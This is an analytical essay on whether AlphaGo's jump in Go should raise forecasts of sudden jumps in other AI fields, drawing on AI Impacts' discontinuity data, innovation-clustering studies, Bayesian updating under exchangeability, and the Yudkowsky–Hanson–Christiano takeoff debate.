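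Jumps are so numerous that 75% of trends with one jump would have another by chance, so the 70% figure is not evidence that one jump makes another more likely. The evidence of clustering is in the other figures in the same row. Far more trends have no jumps than we would expect by chance, and those with jumps average 4.4 each, compared with an expected 2.6. Chance would produce 18 or more trends without jumps far less than once in a million tries.

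The pattern of robust large jumps is almost exactly what we would expect if jumps were independent. The repeat jumps were the second telegraph cable, eight years after the first, and the first intercontinental missile, which broke the record for carrying a weapon across the Atlantic 38 years after an aeroplane had done so.

The two ends of the table differ so much partly because some kinds of measure jump far more often than others. Sixteen trends about features of products, such as the size of ships, account for 73 of the 88 jumps. If we give those trends one rate and the other 22 a lower one, we expect about 11 trends without a jump, which is halfway between the four expected from a single rate and the 18 observed.

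Badly fitting curves also produce repeated jumps. If progress is accelerating but the researcher extends it as a straight line or a steady exponential, one record after another will land above the forecast. In the clearest example, AI Impacts counts eleven moderate jumps in warship tonnage and six in warship displacement, but none in either if ship size is assumed to follow a hyperbola. Across the whole collection, Grace found jumps in all ten trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others. The 20 trends with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have any.

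Still, warships alone can't explain the result. If we remove their 17 jumps and assume that every trend is equally likely to jump, we would expect about six of the 38 trends to have no jump, but at least 18 have none.

The records also differ greatly in length. The figures for the tallest structures go back thousands of years, while those for image recognition cover three annual contests. A longer record is likely to contain more jumps, even at the same yearly rate. For seven of the trends, the researchers had little long-term data and were mostly checking whether a single development stood out. None of the seven had a jump, and they make up over a third of the 18. When AI Impacts counted only the trends it had searched well enough to find a second jump, the share of repeats rose slightly, from 70% to 78% for all jumps and from 17% to 20% for robust large ones.

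Some of the study's trends overlap. Four track the heights of structures, each with five to eight jumps, and the two earliest pyramids appear in several of them. Overlap could distort the comparison for robust large jumps too, so I counted each event once and treated passenger travel and weapons delivery across the Atlantic as one area. This leaves ten events in 20 areas. If the events were independent, we would expect about 7.9 areas to have at least one event and 1.8 to have two or more. The actual numbers are eight and two.

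That is a very good fit, but 14 jumps are too few to support a strong conclusion. If only half the trends could have robust large jumps, a trend that had jumped once would have twice the average rate of further jumps, which would matter to a forecaster. We would then expect about ten trends with at least one jump and three with two or more. The actual counts, 12 and two, would not be very surprising under that assumption either.

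The definition of "robust" also makes repeats harder to find, because the first jump often leaves no clear trend for a second to break, as with the pyramid at Meidum. So the 17% probably underestimates how often trends jump again. The 70%, on the other hand, includes many jumps that appear only because someone extended the wrong curve. I expect there is a real tendency to repeat, if only because some trends are jumpier than others, but the study does not establish one for clear jumps.

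AI Impacts also reports that robust large jumps make up 4.9% of new data points in trends that have at least one, against 1.4% in all trends. Leaving out the trends with no jumps is bound to raise the average, so this difference isn't evidence that a trend that has jumped once is more likely to jump again. Only 12 of the 38 trends had a robust large jump, so we would expect the figure to roughly triple even if every trend had the same underlying rate.

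### Jumps and faster progress

There is better evidence that jumps come with faster progress in the same trend. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a jump. She infers that someone who sees a jump should consider further fast progress much more likely, though she adds that this was a quick observation that needs checking.

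Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, show the pattern well. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducted had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and physicists understood the leading theory to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and in 1987 a related one did so at over 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. A forecast that then returned to the earlier rate would have been wrong almost immediately, because the record reached about 125 kelvin by 1988. AI Impacts puts the new rate at 5.7 kelvin a year.

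The airspeed record had been rising by 16 miles per hour each year until 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, put it 19 years ahead of that trend. The record then rose by 129 miles per hour each year. AlphaGo and its successors also brought a jump followed by faster progress in Go.

The figure of 14 out of 15 is partly a product of the method, because the group's rules often record a change of rate as a jump. It also measures how likely a jump is where the rate has changed, while a forecaster who has seen a jump needs to know how likely it is that the rate has changed.

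By Grace's counts, at least 14 of the 20 trends with jumps had a sharp change of rate at some point, compared with at most one of the 18 trends without jumps. Those 20 trends had 88 jumps in total. If each trend that changed rate sharply did so only once, roughly 14 of the jumps, or about one in six, would mark a change of rate. The true share could be higher, since some trends changed more than once, and it is probably higher for robust jumps, but nobody seems to have calculated it.

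Some of the clearest jumps led to very little. Egypt's pyramids reached 146.5 metres about a century after Djoser's, and then people built nothing taller for nearly four thousand years. Apparently nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for forty years. The *Great Eastern* had lost money for years before its owners sold it. A jump from one extravagant project may have no successors because nobody wants to pay for another. Jumps from a new method or material, such as the 1987 superconductor, seem much more likely to continue.

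### From one trend to another

All of this concerns repeated jumps within a single trend. Even if Go is likely to jump again, protein research or translation may not be. The AlphaZero argument requires that a jump in one trend make jumps in others more likely, and AI Impacts' repeat frequencies don't measure that.

If anything, a strong tendency for jumps to recur within the same trend could weaken the argument. If trends differ greatly in how often they jump, as the row for all jumps in the table suggests, then a jump in Go is good evidence that Go is one of the trends that jump often, but much weaker evidence about the other trends.

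The ten robust large events include one curious link between areas. The *Great Eastern*, a huge jump in ship size, laid the second transatlantic cable. Grace thought it implausible that one jump had caused the other, since the first cable had worked for about a month without the ship's help. She wondered whether the period was unusually favourable to ambitious individuals with expensive projects. Eight of the ten events happened between 1858 and 1957, but we can't tell whether jumps really clustered then, because the researchers chose the cases and had much better data for recent centuries.

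Economists have studied a closely related question for decades, whether major innovations in different industries arrive in clusters. The idea goes back to Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that innovation drives booms and slumps. Later writers credited him with the stronger claim that major innovations come in bursts about fifty years apart, but according to Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, this is not in his writings. Gerhard Mensch, who revived the debate in 1975, suggested that firms neglect new technologies in good times, when existing ones are profitable, and have to develop them in a depression. This would affect many industries at once.

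To test for clusters, researchers count the major innovations in each year and ask whether the counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean. A variance above the mean is called overdispersion, and a common way to model it is the negative binomial distribution, for which

variance = μ + αμ²

where μ is the mean and α measures the extra variation. If α is zero, the formula gives the Poisson case again.

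The rate of major innovations has also risen over time, by 0.5% to 1% a year depending on the data. Tests for clustering have to allow for this, or the busy recent decades will look like a cluster. Silverberg and Verspagen (2000), in *Breaking the Waves*, allowed for the rise using a combined list of innovations from earlier studies. They found overdispersion, meaning that the number of innovations varied more from year to year than chance alone would produce, but no support for any stronger form of clustering. As Silverberg describes the results, there was no regular cycle, and the clusters neither persisted nor set off further innovations. They concluded that people who attribute long economic waves to clusters of innovations had claimed more than the evidence supported.

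*Negative binomial regression* distinguishes two possible causes of overdispersion: some years may have higher rates than others for unmeasured reasons, or each event may make the next more likely. Overdispersion alone therefore does not show that one innovation leads to another. Either cause could support the AlphaZero argument, since a jump in one area would make jumps elsewhere more likely if it directly helped researchers there, and would be evidence of more to come if something had raised the rate in many areas at once. But the effect has to last to be useful in a forecast, and the tests showed no sign that it did.

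Other researchers do find waves of innovation. In *Are There Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?*, Kleinknecht (1990) found little evidence of waves before the mid-nineteenth century but two long waves after it, which were statistically significant in a *t*-test. Silverberg criticises earlier work by Kleinknecht and a co-author for using tests that assume a normal distribution, which is wrong for counts of rare events. He adds that researchers who use a prior dating of the waves to choose which periods to compare may pick periods that had many innovations by chance.

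That criticism doesn't apply to *Cycles in basic innovations* (de Groot and Franses, 2005), which fitted a Poisson model to yearly counts of innovations from 1764 to 1976 and found cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. I am sceptical of the longer ones because the data cover only about three and a half rounds of a 61-year cycle, and a model with five cycles can easily fit chance patterns. If the cycles are real, forecasters should give the current point in each cycle at least as much weight as the latest breakthrough.

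The lists of innovations behind all these studies are unreliable. Compilers mostly relied on expert opinion to decide which innovations were major, and the dates are often disputed. If compilers tended to pick memorable years for innovations that took a decade to develop, that alone would create some bunching. A major innovation also need not involve a jump. Penicillin would qualify for most such lists, but it caused no jump in the trends that AI Impacts examined. This research is therefore only indirect evidence about whether jumps spread. It suggests that major innovations bunch somewhat, but gives little reason to expect that a breakthrough in one industry this year will be followed by breakthroughs in others next year.

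## How far one jump should move an estimate

A jump in Go can be evidence about protein research without affecting it. Imagine a batch of bent coins that all have the same unknown chance of coming up heads. Heads on one coin doesn't affect the next, but it is a reason to think the whole batch favours heads more than we had supposed. The AlphaZero argument can work the same way. If every area of AI has the same unknown chance of jumping, a jump in one should raise our estimate of that chance for all of them. Probability theory has a standard way to calculate how much to raise it.

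### One unknown rate

The simplest version treats the fronts as exchangeable, meaning we know nothing that makes one more likely to jump than another. If two fronts out of five have jumped, our forecast for a sixth is the same whichever two they were. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, describe this as judging that "labels do not matter". The judgement is about what the forecaster knows. In their example, someone draws balls from an urn that holds two colours in a fixed but unknown proportion. A person who doesn't know the proportion has to reason as if it had been chosen at random, even though it wasn't.

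The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved what follows from this judgement. As Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, explains, anyone who judges an endless sequence of fronts to be exchangeable must give a particular pattern of *h* jumps in *n* fronts the probability

∫ p^h (1 − p)^(n−h) dμ(p)

Here *p* is a rate that all the fronts share, and μ describes how likely we think each possible value of *p* is. The integral averages over those values. We can therefore forecast exchangeable fronts as if they were coins with the same unknown bias.

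The theorem leaves μ open. The usual choice is a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 that two numbers, *a* and *b*, control. Its mean is a ÷ (a + b), and updating it takes only addition. After *k* jumps in *n* fronts, the chance of a jump on the next front is

(a + k) ÷ (a + b + n)

This is what we would get by pretending that we had already seen *a* jumps in *a + b* fronts before we began.

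Suppose we start with a 2% chance that a front jumps in a given period. This figure is only an illustration, because historical rates depend too much on how we count jumps to give us a firm number. Two people can agree on 2% but differ widely in how confident they are in it. A firm prior, Beta(1, 49), has the same weight as observations of fifty fronts, while a loose one, Beta(0.1, 4.9), has the weight of five.

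| What we observe | Estimate with the firm prior | Estimate with the loose prior |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| One jump on the only front watched | 3.9% | 18% |
| One jump in 20 fronts | 2.9% | 4.4% |
| One jump in 50 fronts | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| One jump in 100 fronts | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| No jumps in 20 fronts | 1.4% | 0.4% |

If Go is the only area we have watched, the two people's estimates now differ almost fivefold. If we add nineteen areas that had no jump, most of that difference disappears. With fifty areas in total, their estimates are the same, because both expected one jump in fifty. With a hundred areas and still only one jump, both should lower their estimates, because they expected two.

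The estimate fell in that last result because 99 of the 100 fronts were quiet. In this model a jump can never lower the estimate. Someone who has already counted the 99 quiet fronts has an estimate of 0.7% with the firm prior and 0.1% with the loose one. When the hundredth front jumps, these rise to 1.3% and 1.0%, which are still below the estimates before any fronts were counted. Two people arguing about whether AlphaZero should raise or lower the estimate may therefore both be right, if one compares today's estimate with the one just before the news and the other compares it with what they believed before looking at AI at all.

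### How firm should the prior be?

For exchangeable fronts in general, with or without a beta prior, the chance of a jump on a second front after a jump on the first is

m + (variance ÷ m)

where *m* is our starting estimate and the variance measures how unsure we are of the rate. If we knew the rate to be exactly 2%, the variance would be zero and a jump would teach us nothing. So whether one jump should raise our expectation is the easy part: it should, unless we were already certain. The amount depends on how uncertain we were beforehand.

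The loose prior is a strange thing to believe, even though its mean is a modest 2%. It gives a 61% chance that the rate is below one in a thousand and a 6% chance that it is above one in ten. Someone with this prior thinks that AI fronts probably almost never jump, but that there is a small chance they jump often. A single jump cuts the chance of a rate below one in a thousand from 61% to 0.3%, which is why the estimate rises from 2% to 18%. Even the firm prior allows a wide range of rates, with 90% of its probability between about 0.1% and 6%, more than a fiftyfold difference.

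Tom Davidson faced the same choice in a report on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He treated each year as a trial that might produce AGI, and he set the starting estimate separately from the speed of updating. He did this because the obvious tool, Laplace's rule of succession (the updating formula with *a* and *b* both equal to 1), would have given the people who founded AI research in 1956 a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten, as Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out. Davidson controlled the speed of updating through a number of "virtual successes", the *a* of the formula. With one virtual success, a hundred failures reduce an estimate of 1/100 to 1/200. With ten, they reduce it only to 1/110.

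He used one virtual success for most of the report, partly because he thought fifty years of failure would not much surprise someone who began at 1/100, and so should not lower their estimate to 1/600. The formula gives exactly 1/600 with 0.1 virtual successes.

The firm prior for jumps has one virtual success and the loose prior has 0.1, so by Davidson's standard the loose prior moves too fast. His case is different in one respect, because AI may be unlike every earlier technology, which is a good reason to be unsure of its jump rate. But justifying 18% would take a lot of uncertainty. A rise from 2% to perhaps 4% or 5% seems more defensible after a genuine jump on the only front anyone had watched.

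For Go, it is also doubtful that there was a jump at all. If we give a 50% chance that AlphaGo was a real discontinuity, the estimate should be halfway between the estimates for a jump and for no jump, which is 2.9% with the firm prior and 10% with the loose one.

### What the quiet fronts do

Comparing just two possible rates, 2% and 10%, makes it easier to see why the number of fronts matters so much. The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability at one rate divided by its probability at the other. Multiplying our earlier odds by this ratio gives our new odds.

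A jump on one front that we chose in advance is five times as likely at the 10% rate, so it favours the higher rate 5 to 1. A quiet front has a 90% chance at the higher rate and a 98% chance at the lower one, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.92. One quiet front hardly matters, but nineteen of them multiply the ratio by about 0.2 and cancel the jump completely. Exactly one jump in *n* fronts gives a ratio of

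5 × (0.90 ÷ 0.98)^(n−1)

With twenty fronts, this comes to 0.99. The chance of exactly one jump in twenty is about 27% at either rate, so observing it gives us almost no evidence about which rate is right.

| Number of fronts | Odds for the 10% rate if exactly one jumped | Odds for the 10% rate if at least one jumped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 5 | 3.6 to 1 | 4.3 to 1 |
| 20 | 1 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
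| 50 | 1 to 13 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 100 | 1 to 900 | 1.15 to 1 |

The columns differ in how much the observer knows. Someone who has examined a hundred fronts and found only one jump has overwhelming evidence for the lower rate. But learning only that at least one of the hundred jumped says almost nothing about the rate, because there was an 87% chance of that even at the lower rate.

Suppose we began with a 10% chance that the higher rate was correct. A jump on a single front we had picked in advance would raise that to 36%. Learning only that at least one of a hundred fronts had jumped would raise it to 11%. If we surveyed all hundred and found exactly one jump, it would fall to about one in 8,000.

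### Jumps get noticed because they are jumps

All three of those observations could produce the same headline, "AI makes sudden leap in Go". How strong the headline is as evidence depends on how we came to see it. If we had picked Go beforehand and would have heard the result either way, it is worth 5 to 1. If journalists scan a hundred fronts and report whichever one jumps, it is worth 1.15 to 1. Knowing that the front was Go doesn't help in the second case, because the fronts are exchangeable and each is equally likely to be in the headline whatever the rate is.

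The real case falls between these. Researchers had treated Go as a major target for decades, so nobody picked it out of a list of obscure measures after the fact. But people would have told the same story about a sudden leap in translation, speech recognition or theorem proving. If about ten areas were that prominent, and we know only that at least one of them jumped, the ratio is about 3.6 to 1. Learning what happened in the other nine would change the ratio again. If none of them jumped, it would fall to 2.3 to 1.

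Selection also affects the evidence from areas with no reported jump, because people rarely announce that nothing unusual happened. AI Impacts relied on such areas in its reply to the AlphaZero argument, but had not examined them especially closely. An area that nobody has checked is weaker evidence than one that somebody has checked and found smooth. If observers notice only half of all jumps, the lack of a reported jump in an area is about half as strong as evidence, and it takes 39 such areas instead of 19 to offset one known jump. If observers would notice no jumps, the lack of a report is not evidence at all.

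We can make two opposite errors here, treating a famous jump as though we had drawn it at random or assuming that somebody has tested every area without a famous jump. The only real way to avoid both errors is to list the areas before looking for jumps and then examine all of them.

### Counting fronts that overlap

Anyone compiling such a list has to decide what counts as one front. AlphaZero's results in chess, shogi and Go came from one method and one laboratory. If all three were jumps and we counted each as a separate front, they would raise the firm prior to 7.5% and the loose one to 39%. If we counted them as one event on one front, the figures would be 3.9% and 18%, as before.

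The historical trends overlap in the same way. AI Impacts counts Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, as a jump in the speed of messages across the Atlantic, and also lists a jump that year in the speed of military payloads.

Overlap among the quiet fronts has the opposite effect. Suppose our twenty fronts are twenty benchmarks in four families, such as programming or mathematics, and that the benchmarks in each family always move together. We have then seen one jump in four fronts, not one in twenty. The evidence, which had seemed neutral, now favours the 10% rate by 3.9 to 1, and the loose prior's estimate rises from 4.4% to 12%. Hundreds of smooth benchmark curves are therefore a weak reason to dismiss AlphaZero, because many of them track the same few models on similar questions.

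One way to test whether two jumps are separate evidence is to ask whether one measure could have jumped while the other stayed on trend. If not, the two jumps should count as one. If the measures partly overlap, the jumps should count as something between one and two, but no simple rule will give the exact number.

Dividing fronts more finely also changes how often they jump. AI Impacts expects miles of travel per dollar to be more discontinuous for one brand of scooter than for all scooters, and more discontinuous for all scooters than for transport as a whole. A 2% prior for broad fronts would therefore be too low for narrow ones. Davidson had a similar problem with time, because Laplace's rule gives different answers depending on whether each trial is a day or a year. He changed the starting probability along with the definition of a trial, so that trivial redefinitions didn't change the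 forecast. The same approach would work here, with a higher starting rate for narrower fronts.

### Games and everything else

So far, we have assumed that every front is equally informative, which is hard to maintain once we know which front jumped. *BDA3 Chapter 5 Exercise 6*, a worked solution to an exercise in Andrew Gelman's textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis*, concerns divorce rates in eight American states, including Utah and Nevada. The figures are exchangeable if we don't know which one belongs to which state. They stop being exchangeable if we learn that the one we have to predict is Nevada's, because Nevada was known for easy divorce. Similarly, we know which AI front is which, and Go has exact rules, a clear winner and unlimited free practice, so it is hard to treat Go as interchangeable with the other fronts.

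Philosophers have long disagreed about what to assume when we can't say how much such differences matter. Rudolf Carnap, in his early work, thought that reason requires us to treat cases symmetrically when we lack relevant knowledge. According to Huttegger, de Finetti saw exchangeability as a personal judgement that presupposes knowledge of the situation. De Finetti's view fits this case better, because knowing little about protein research is not evidence that it resembles Go.

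De Finetti's alternative was partial exchangeability, in which cases are interchangeable within a group but not between groups. For example, *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) notes that we might treat students' exam results as exchangeable within a school but not across schools. A tutorial for the statistical software Stan describes three options for yes-or-no data. Complete pooling assumes that all groups have the same rate, no pooling assumes that the groups are unrelated, and partial pooling estimates how similar they are. Doctors use partial pooling when they test one drug on several forms of a disease. *Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Binary Responses* (Brock, 2023) works through a sarcoma trial of this kind, in which good results in one subtype raise expectations for the others.

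To apply this to AI, give games one jump rate and all other fronts another. Each rate has the same prior as before, with a mean of 2%, and the two rates have a correlation of *r*. After a jump in Go, the estimate for another game rises just as it did earlier, to 3.9% or 18%. The estimate for a front outside games becomes

2% + r × (the rise in the estimate for another game)

| Correlation between the two rates | Front outside games, firm prior | Front outside games, loose prior |
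|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single shared rate) | 3.9% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 3.0% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 2.5% | 6.1% |
| 0 (unrelated rates) | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The two ends of the table match the limiting cases that *Measuring Partial Exchangeability with Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Catalano, Lavenant and Mascari, 2025) describes. An observation in one group is as informative about the other group as a direct observation of it if their rates are identical, and has no bearing on it if the rates are independent. The calculation can't supply the value of *r*, which depends on whether jumps in games and in other areas of AI share causes.

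The effect of one jump also depends on what we already know about other fronts. Suppose games and other fronts are as likely to share one rate as to have unrelated rates, so *r* is 0.5, and we have watched twenty fronts outside games without seeing a jump. Before the news about Go, our estimate for the next such front is 1.4% with the firm prior and 0.4% with the loose one. The news raises these to 2.0% and 1.0%. It would have added one percentage point with the firm prior and eight with the loose one if we had no record outside games, but with this record it adds about 0.6 points with either prior.

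A jump in games while other areas stay quiet also makes it less likely that games and those areas share a rate. But the jump's influence on estimates for other areas would fade even without that contrast. In a simple model of two groups, Catalano and colleagues show that the correlation between the groups' unknown averages falls towards zero as either group's record grows, whatever the observations are, unless the averages were perfectly correlated to begin with. Evidence from games is most useful for areas we know almost nothing about, and it adds little to the estimate for an area with a long record of its own.

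The correlation could also be negative mathematically, though there is no particular reason to believe this about AI. *Nonparametric priors with full-range borrowing of information* (2023) discusses groups that tend to differ in opposite directions, whose estimates should not be pulled together. If success in games drew researchers and chips away from other work, *r* might be −0.25, and the firm prior's estimate for a front outside games would fall to 1.5%.

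### Would a jump vindicate the people who expected it?

We can use the same arithmetic to test AI Impacts' other point, that a confirmed jump would make the popular expectation of jumps look well founded. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that the people who expect jumps have good reasons, and that the chance of a jump on any one front is 10% if they do and 2% if they don't. Our starting estimate for a front is then 3.6%. If a front we chose in advance jumps, the chance that they have good reasons rises to 56%, and our estimate for other fronts rises to 6.4%. If we know only that at least one of a hundred fronts jumped, the figures are 22% and 3.8%.

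The effect is therefore real, though selection weakens it as much as it weakens everything else. It is also easy to count twice. Those people's opinion moved our estimate only because we had already used it to give the 10% rate some credence. A forecaster whose prior already reflects the popular view should update by the ordinary rule and make no further adjustment. AI Impacts' point is best read as a reason for forecasters who relied only on historical frequencies to start with a looser prior.

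The believers deserve credit only if they also gave the event a higher probability than others did. Predicting that AI will jump somewhere, some day deserves hardly any credit, since that is likely at almost any rate of jumps. A thousand believers also don't count as a thousand independent forecasters if most of them took the idea from the same few writers.

A public bet from 2022 shows how much credit a forecaster can earn from one result. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects fairly smooth progress, gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote that if Yudkowsky won, he should get one "bit" of credit. A bit is a factor of two, the ratio of 16% to 8%. If no AI had won gold by then, Christiano would have earned much less, only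 about 1.08 to 1 according to a commenter on the post, because both men thought that result was more likely.

Christiano also said in advance how much the medal would change his mind. It might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise in the power of AI, from 30% to 50%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2.3 to 1. A medal by a given date need not be a discontinuity, but the bet named an area of AI beforehand and put both sides' numbers on record, as a good test of foresight should. Even so, losing the bet would have only slightly more than doubled his odds of a hard takeoff.

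By that standard, AlphaGo should earn the people who expected jumps well under one bit, since even Yudkowsky had not predicted it.

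## Whether the cause of a jump is local or shared

The cause of a jump in Go mostly determines how much the jump should change our expectations for translation or protein research. If DeepMind got its result by spending heavily on one game, the cause was local, and the jump is weak evidence about other fields. If the result came from a new way of training neural networks that would also work elsewhere, the cause was shared. The cause therefore roughly determines how high we should set *r*, the correlation between the jump rates in games and in other areas.

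### Yudkowsky's case for a shared cause

Yudkowsky argued for a shared cause in October 2017, just after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. He was returning to a debate with the economist Robin Hanson that began in 2008. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that can improve itself could leave everyone else far behind within weeks or hours, an event he calls "foom". Hanson expects many AI systems, built by many firms that trade parts and knowledge, to improve together.

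As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson saw two obstacles to sudden gains. An AI would have to absorb the knowledge that people have accumulated in each field, and it would need many specialised components that no laboratory could build alone. In MIRI's post, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero had overcome both. Go players had spent centuries working out opening patterns and tactics. The program used none of this, yet it beat the version that had learned from human games, and it was also simpler. He thought that any group unable to build its own lacked either Google's chips or DeepMind's skill at using published ideas.

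He also concluded that very fast gains seemed possible without self-improvement. Most of his argument for foom had relied on an AI that redesigns itself. But in about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any person, and none of them had redesigned itself.

The argument is weakest where it generalizes from Go to other areas. Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, and answered that people had still needed centuries to learn it. He said that anyone who expects the real world to be much harder to learn should write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it. That was a fair request, and later results provide a good deal of evidence about that assumption.

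### Hanson's replies

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, and computer science already had many. Sorting algorithms and linear regression are simple, work in a huge range of fields and do their jobs far better than people can. Yet we still solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and he expects general AI to need the same. On his view, finding another tool is little evidence that a few will ever be enough. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a review of both men's predictions, Hanson's view had always allowed for quick progress in narrow tools without much accumulated knowledge.

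He had made a related argument about the first AlphaGo in March 2016, on his blog Overcoming Bias. Progress in single products often comes in jumps, because a small team working in secret can sometimes improve one product a great deal with one idea. A nation's economy combines the work of so many teams that no one innovation matters much to the total. A Go program is more like a product, but human-level AI would be more like a nation, because it would have to handle almost every mental task that matters to an economy. On this view, AlphaGo could be a real jump without being unusual for software.

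Hanson also said that people who think AI is different could persuade him by assembling a dataset of software projects and innovations and showing that some group of AI programs has had unusually broad and lumpy gains. In 2018, again on Overcoming Bias, he compared AlphaGo Zero to one big earthquake, which shouldn't much change our estimate of how often big earthquakes happen. He thought two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed using citations to test whether machine learning is lumpier than other fields. Citations to research papers follow nearly the same curve in most fields once we divide by the field's average, so if machine learning is lumpier, its citations should be unusually concentrated on a few papers.

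The argument that AlphaGo Zero's method was just one more tool does not account for differences between tools. A method that improves results in fifty fields is stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's view than one that improves results in two. Hanson denied that AlphaGo Zero's method gave a bigger advantage over a wider range of tasks than earlier tools had, but nobody could know in 2017 whether he was right, because that depended on where else the method would work.

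Hanson's comparison of AI to a national economy works only if advances in different areas arrive separately. An economy grows smoothly partly because a better washing machine doesn't improve steelmaking. If one training method improved translation, programming and chemistry in the same year, the average across areas would jump. Hanson's argument therefore can't show that causes are mostly local, because it assumes they are.

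Hanson's citation test may not measure lumpiness. The study he quotes partly attributes the common curve to researchers' tendency to cite papers that others have already cited, which could produce similar curves whether a field's progress is smooth or lumpy. He soon raised another concern, that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. He said what he expected the data to show but did not analyse any. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (Hanson, 2023), he still held that very lumpy advances, broadly useful advances and advances that a project keeps secret for long are each quite rare.

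A reader's comment on the 2016 post contains a little of the data he asked for. Arimaa is a board game designed to be hard for computers, and a program beat its best human players in 2015. The program had gained about 400 Elo points in its last year of development. A couple of changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and the rest were small. A sudden victory can therefore come from many modest improvements. AlphaGo Zero's progress was lumpier, since two changes to its network were worth around 600 points each. Even among board games, we can't infer from one program's history how lumpy another's progress will be.

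### What Go has that most fields lack

In the comments on MIRI's post, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz listed the features that make Go suitable for AlphaGo Zero's method. The game has a limited number of moves and no element of chance. Both players see the whole board. The rules determine exactly who has won, and a program needs no intermediate goals. With few exceptions, only the current position matters, not how the players reached it.

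These features let the program play a huge number of practice games quickly. Another commenter estimated that a serious player who plays two games a day for sixty years plays about 44,000 games. AlphaGo Zero played about five million in three days, more than a hundred times as many. If each trial took a day in a laboratory, five million trials run one after another would take nearly 14,000 years. Other commenters pointed out that people learn more from studying and discussing positions than from playing many games, so the comparison is weak evidence of which learner is more efficient. But it does show how heavily the method depends on fast practice.

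Exact rules also let the program calculate what follows from each possible move, which its search requires. A clear result gives the program a reliable signal to learn from. A program that designs company strategies has neither exact rules nor a clear result. It can't replay a market a million times, and people may disagree for years about whether a strategy worked.

People can easily underestimate how widely a method applies, though. One commenter doubted that the method would do well even at chess, because the board is small, short tactical sequences often decide the game, and conventional programs can search much faster than one slowed by a neural network. He suspected that the best chess program might not use a neural network at all. Less than two months later, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a conventional program. He then estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much processing power,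 enough to add perhaps 240 Elo points to a conventional program's rating, which is more than AlphaZero's margin of victory. That was a reasonable defence in 2017, but Stockfish's developers added a neural network in 2020.

### The spending explanation

Another possibility is that the jump at Go came from DeepMind spending far more on the problem than anyone before it. The jump would then be little evidence about valuable fields, where well-funded groups already compete and a newcomer can't easily outspend them all. Christiano took this view in a conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky published in 2021. He said that rapid progress at Go was possible because there had been "extremely little investment" in it, and that even the early version of AlphaGo had involved much more engineering than any previous Go program.

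Some independent evidence supports this. Brundage reported that, about a year before AlphaGo, game researchers had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress in Go. They had identified the cause in advance, which is better evidence than an explanation proposed afterwards.

But spending can't be the whole explanation. Facebook also had researchers working on Go, and its program did not reach professional level. AlphaGo Zero needed far less hardware to play than the version that beat Lee Sedol. Spending also produces a jump only if the necessary methods exist. Twenty years earlier, a large budget would have paid for a bigger team and faster computers, but not for a network that could predict a strong player's move from a Go position more than half the time.

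The budget may have been partly a result of the new methods. Deep learning made an expensive attempt at Go look worthwhile, and it could do the same for expensive attempts in other fields. In that case, the bursts of spending would share a cause even though each one acts on a single field.

Progress may also look more sudden from outside a lab than from inside it. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* asks whether Go strength jumped inside DeepMind too, how many designs the team tried, and how good the second-best was. If the private versions improved in small steps, the public saw a jump partly because the team announced only a finished program. The underlying research would then have been more gradual than it looked, though competitors would have been just as surprised. DeepMind's published ratings cover the versions it announced and not the designs it abandoned, so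 they can't answer these questions.

The spending explanation is reassuring about general AI only if no group can outspend the others as DeepMind did in Go. One group might do so if few were seriously trying to build general AI when it came within reach. Several large companies are now competing to build it, so a spending gap as large as the one in Go is less likely than it would have been in 2017.

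### Should AlphaGo have surprised a gradualist?

By then, Christiano had succeeded Hanson as the leading defender of gradual progress, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky repeatedly said that AlphaGo should have surprised people with Christiano's view. Christiano denied that it had been much of a surprise and tried to show this with numbers.

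He first measured progress in handicap stones. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. They were at about 4 or 5 amateur dan in 2012, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger. By this measure, that version was close to the trend, especially since extra computing power explained about one of those stones. The best later version gained about eight more stones, which put it seven to ten stones ahead of the trend. Computing power explained about three of these, so he estimated that it was five or six years ahead of the trend.

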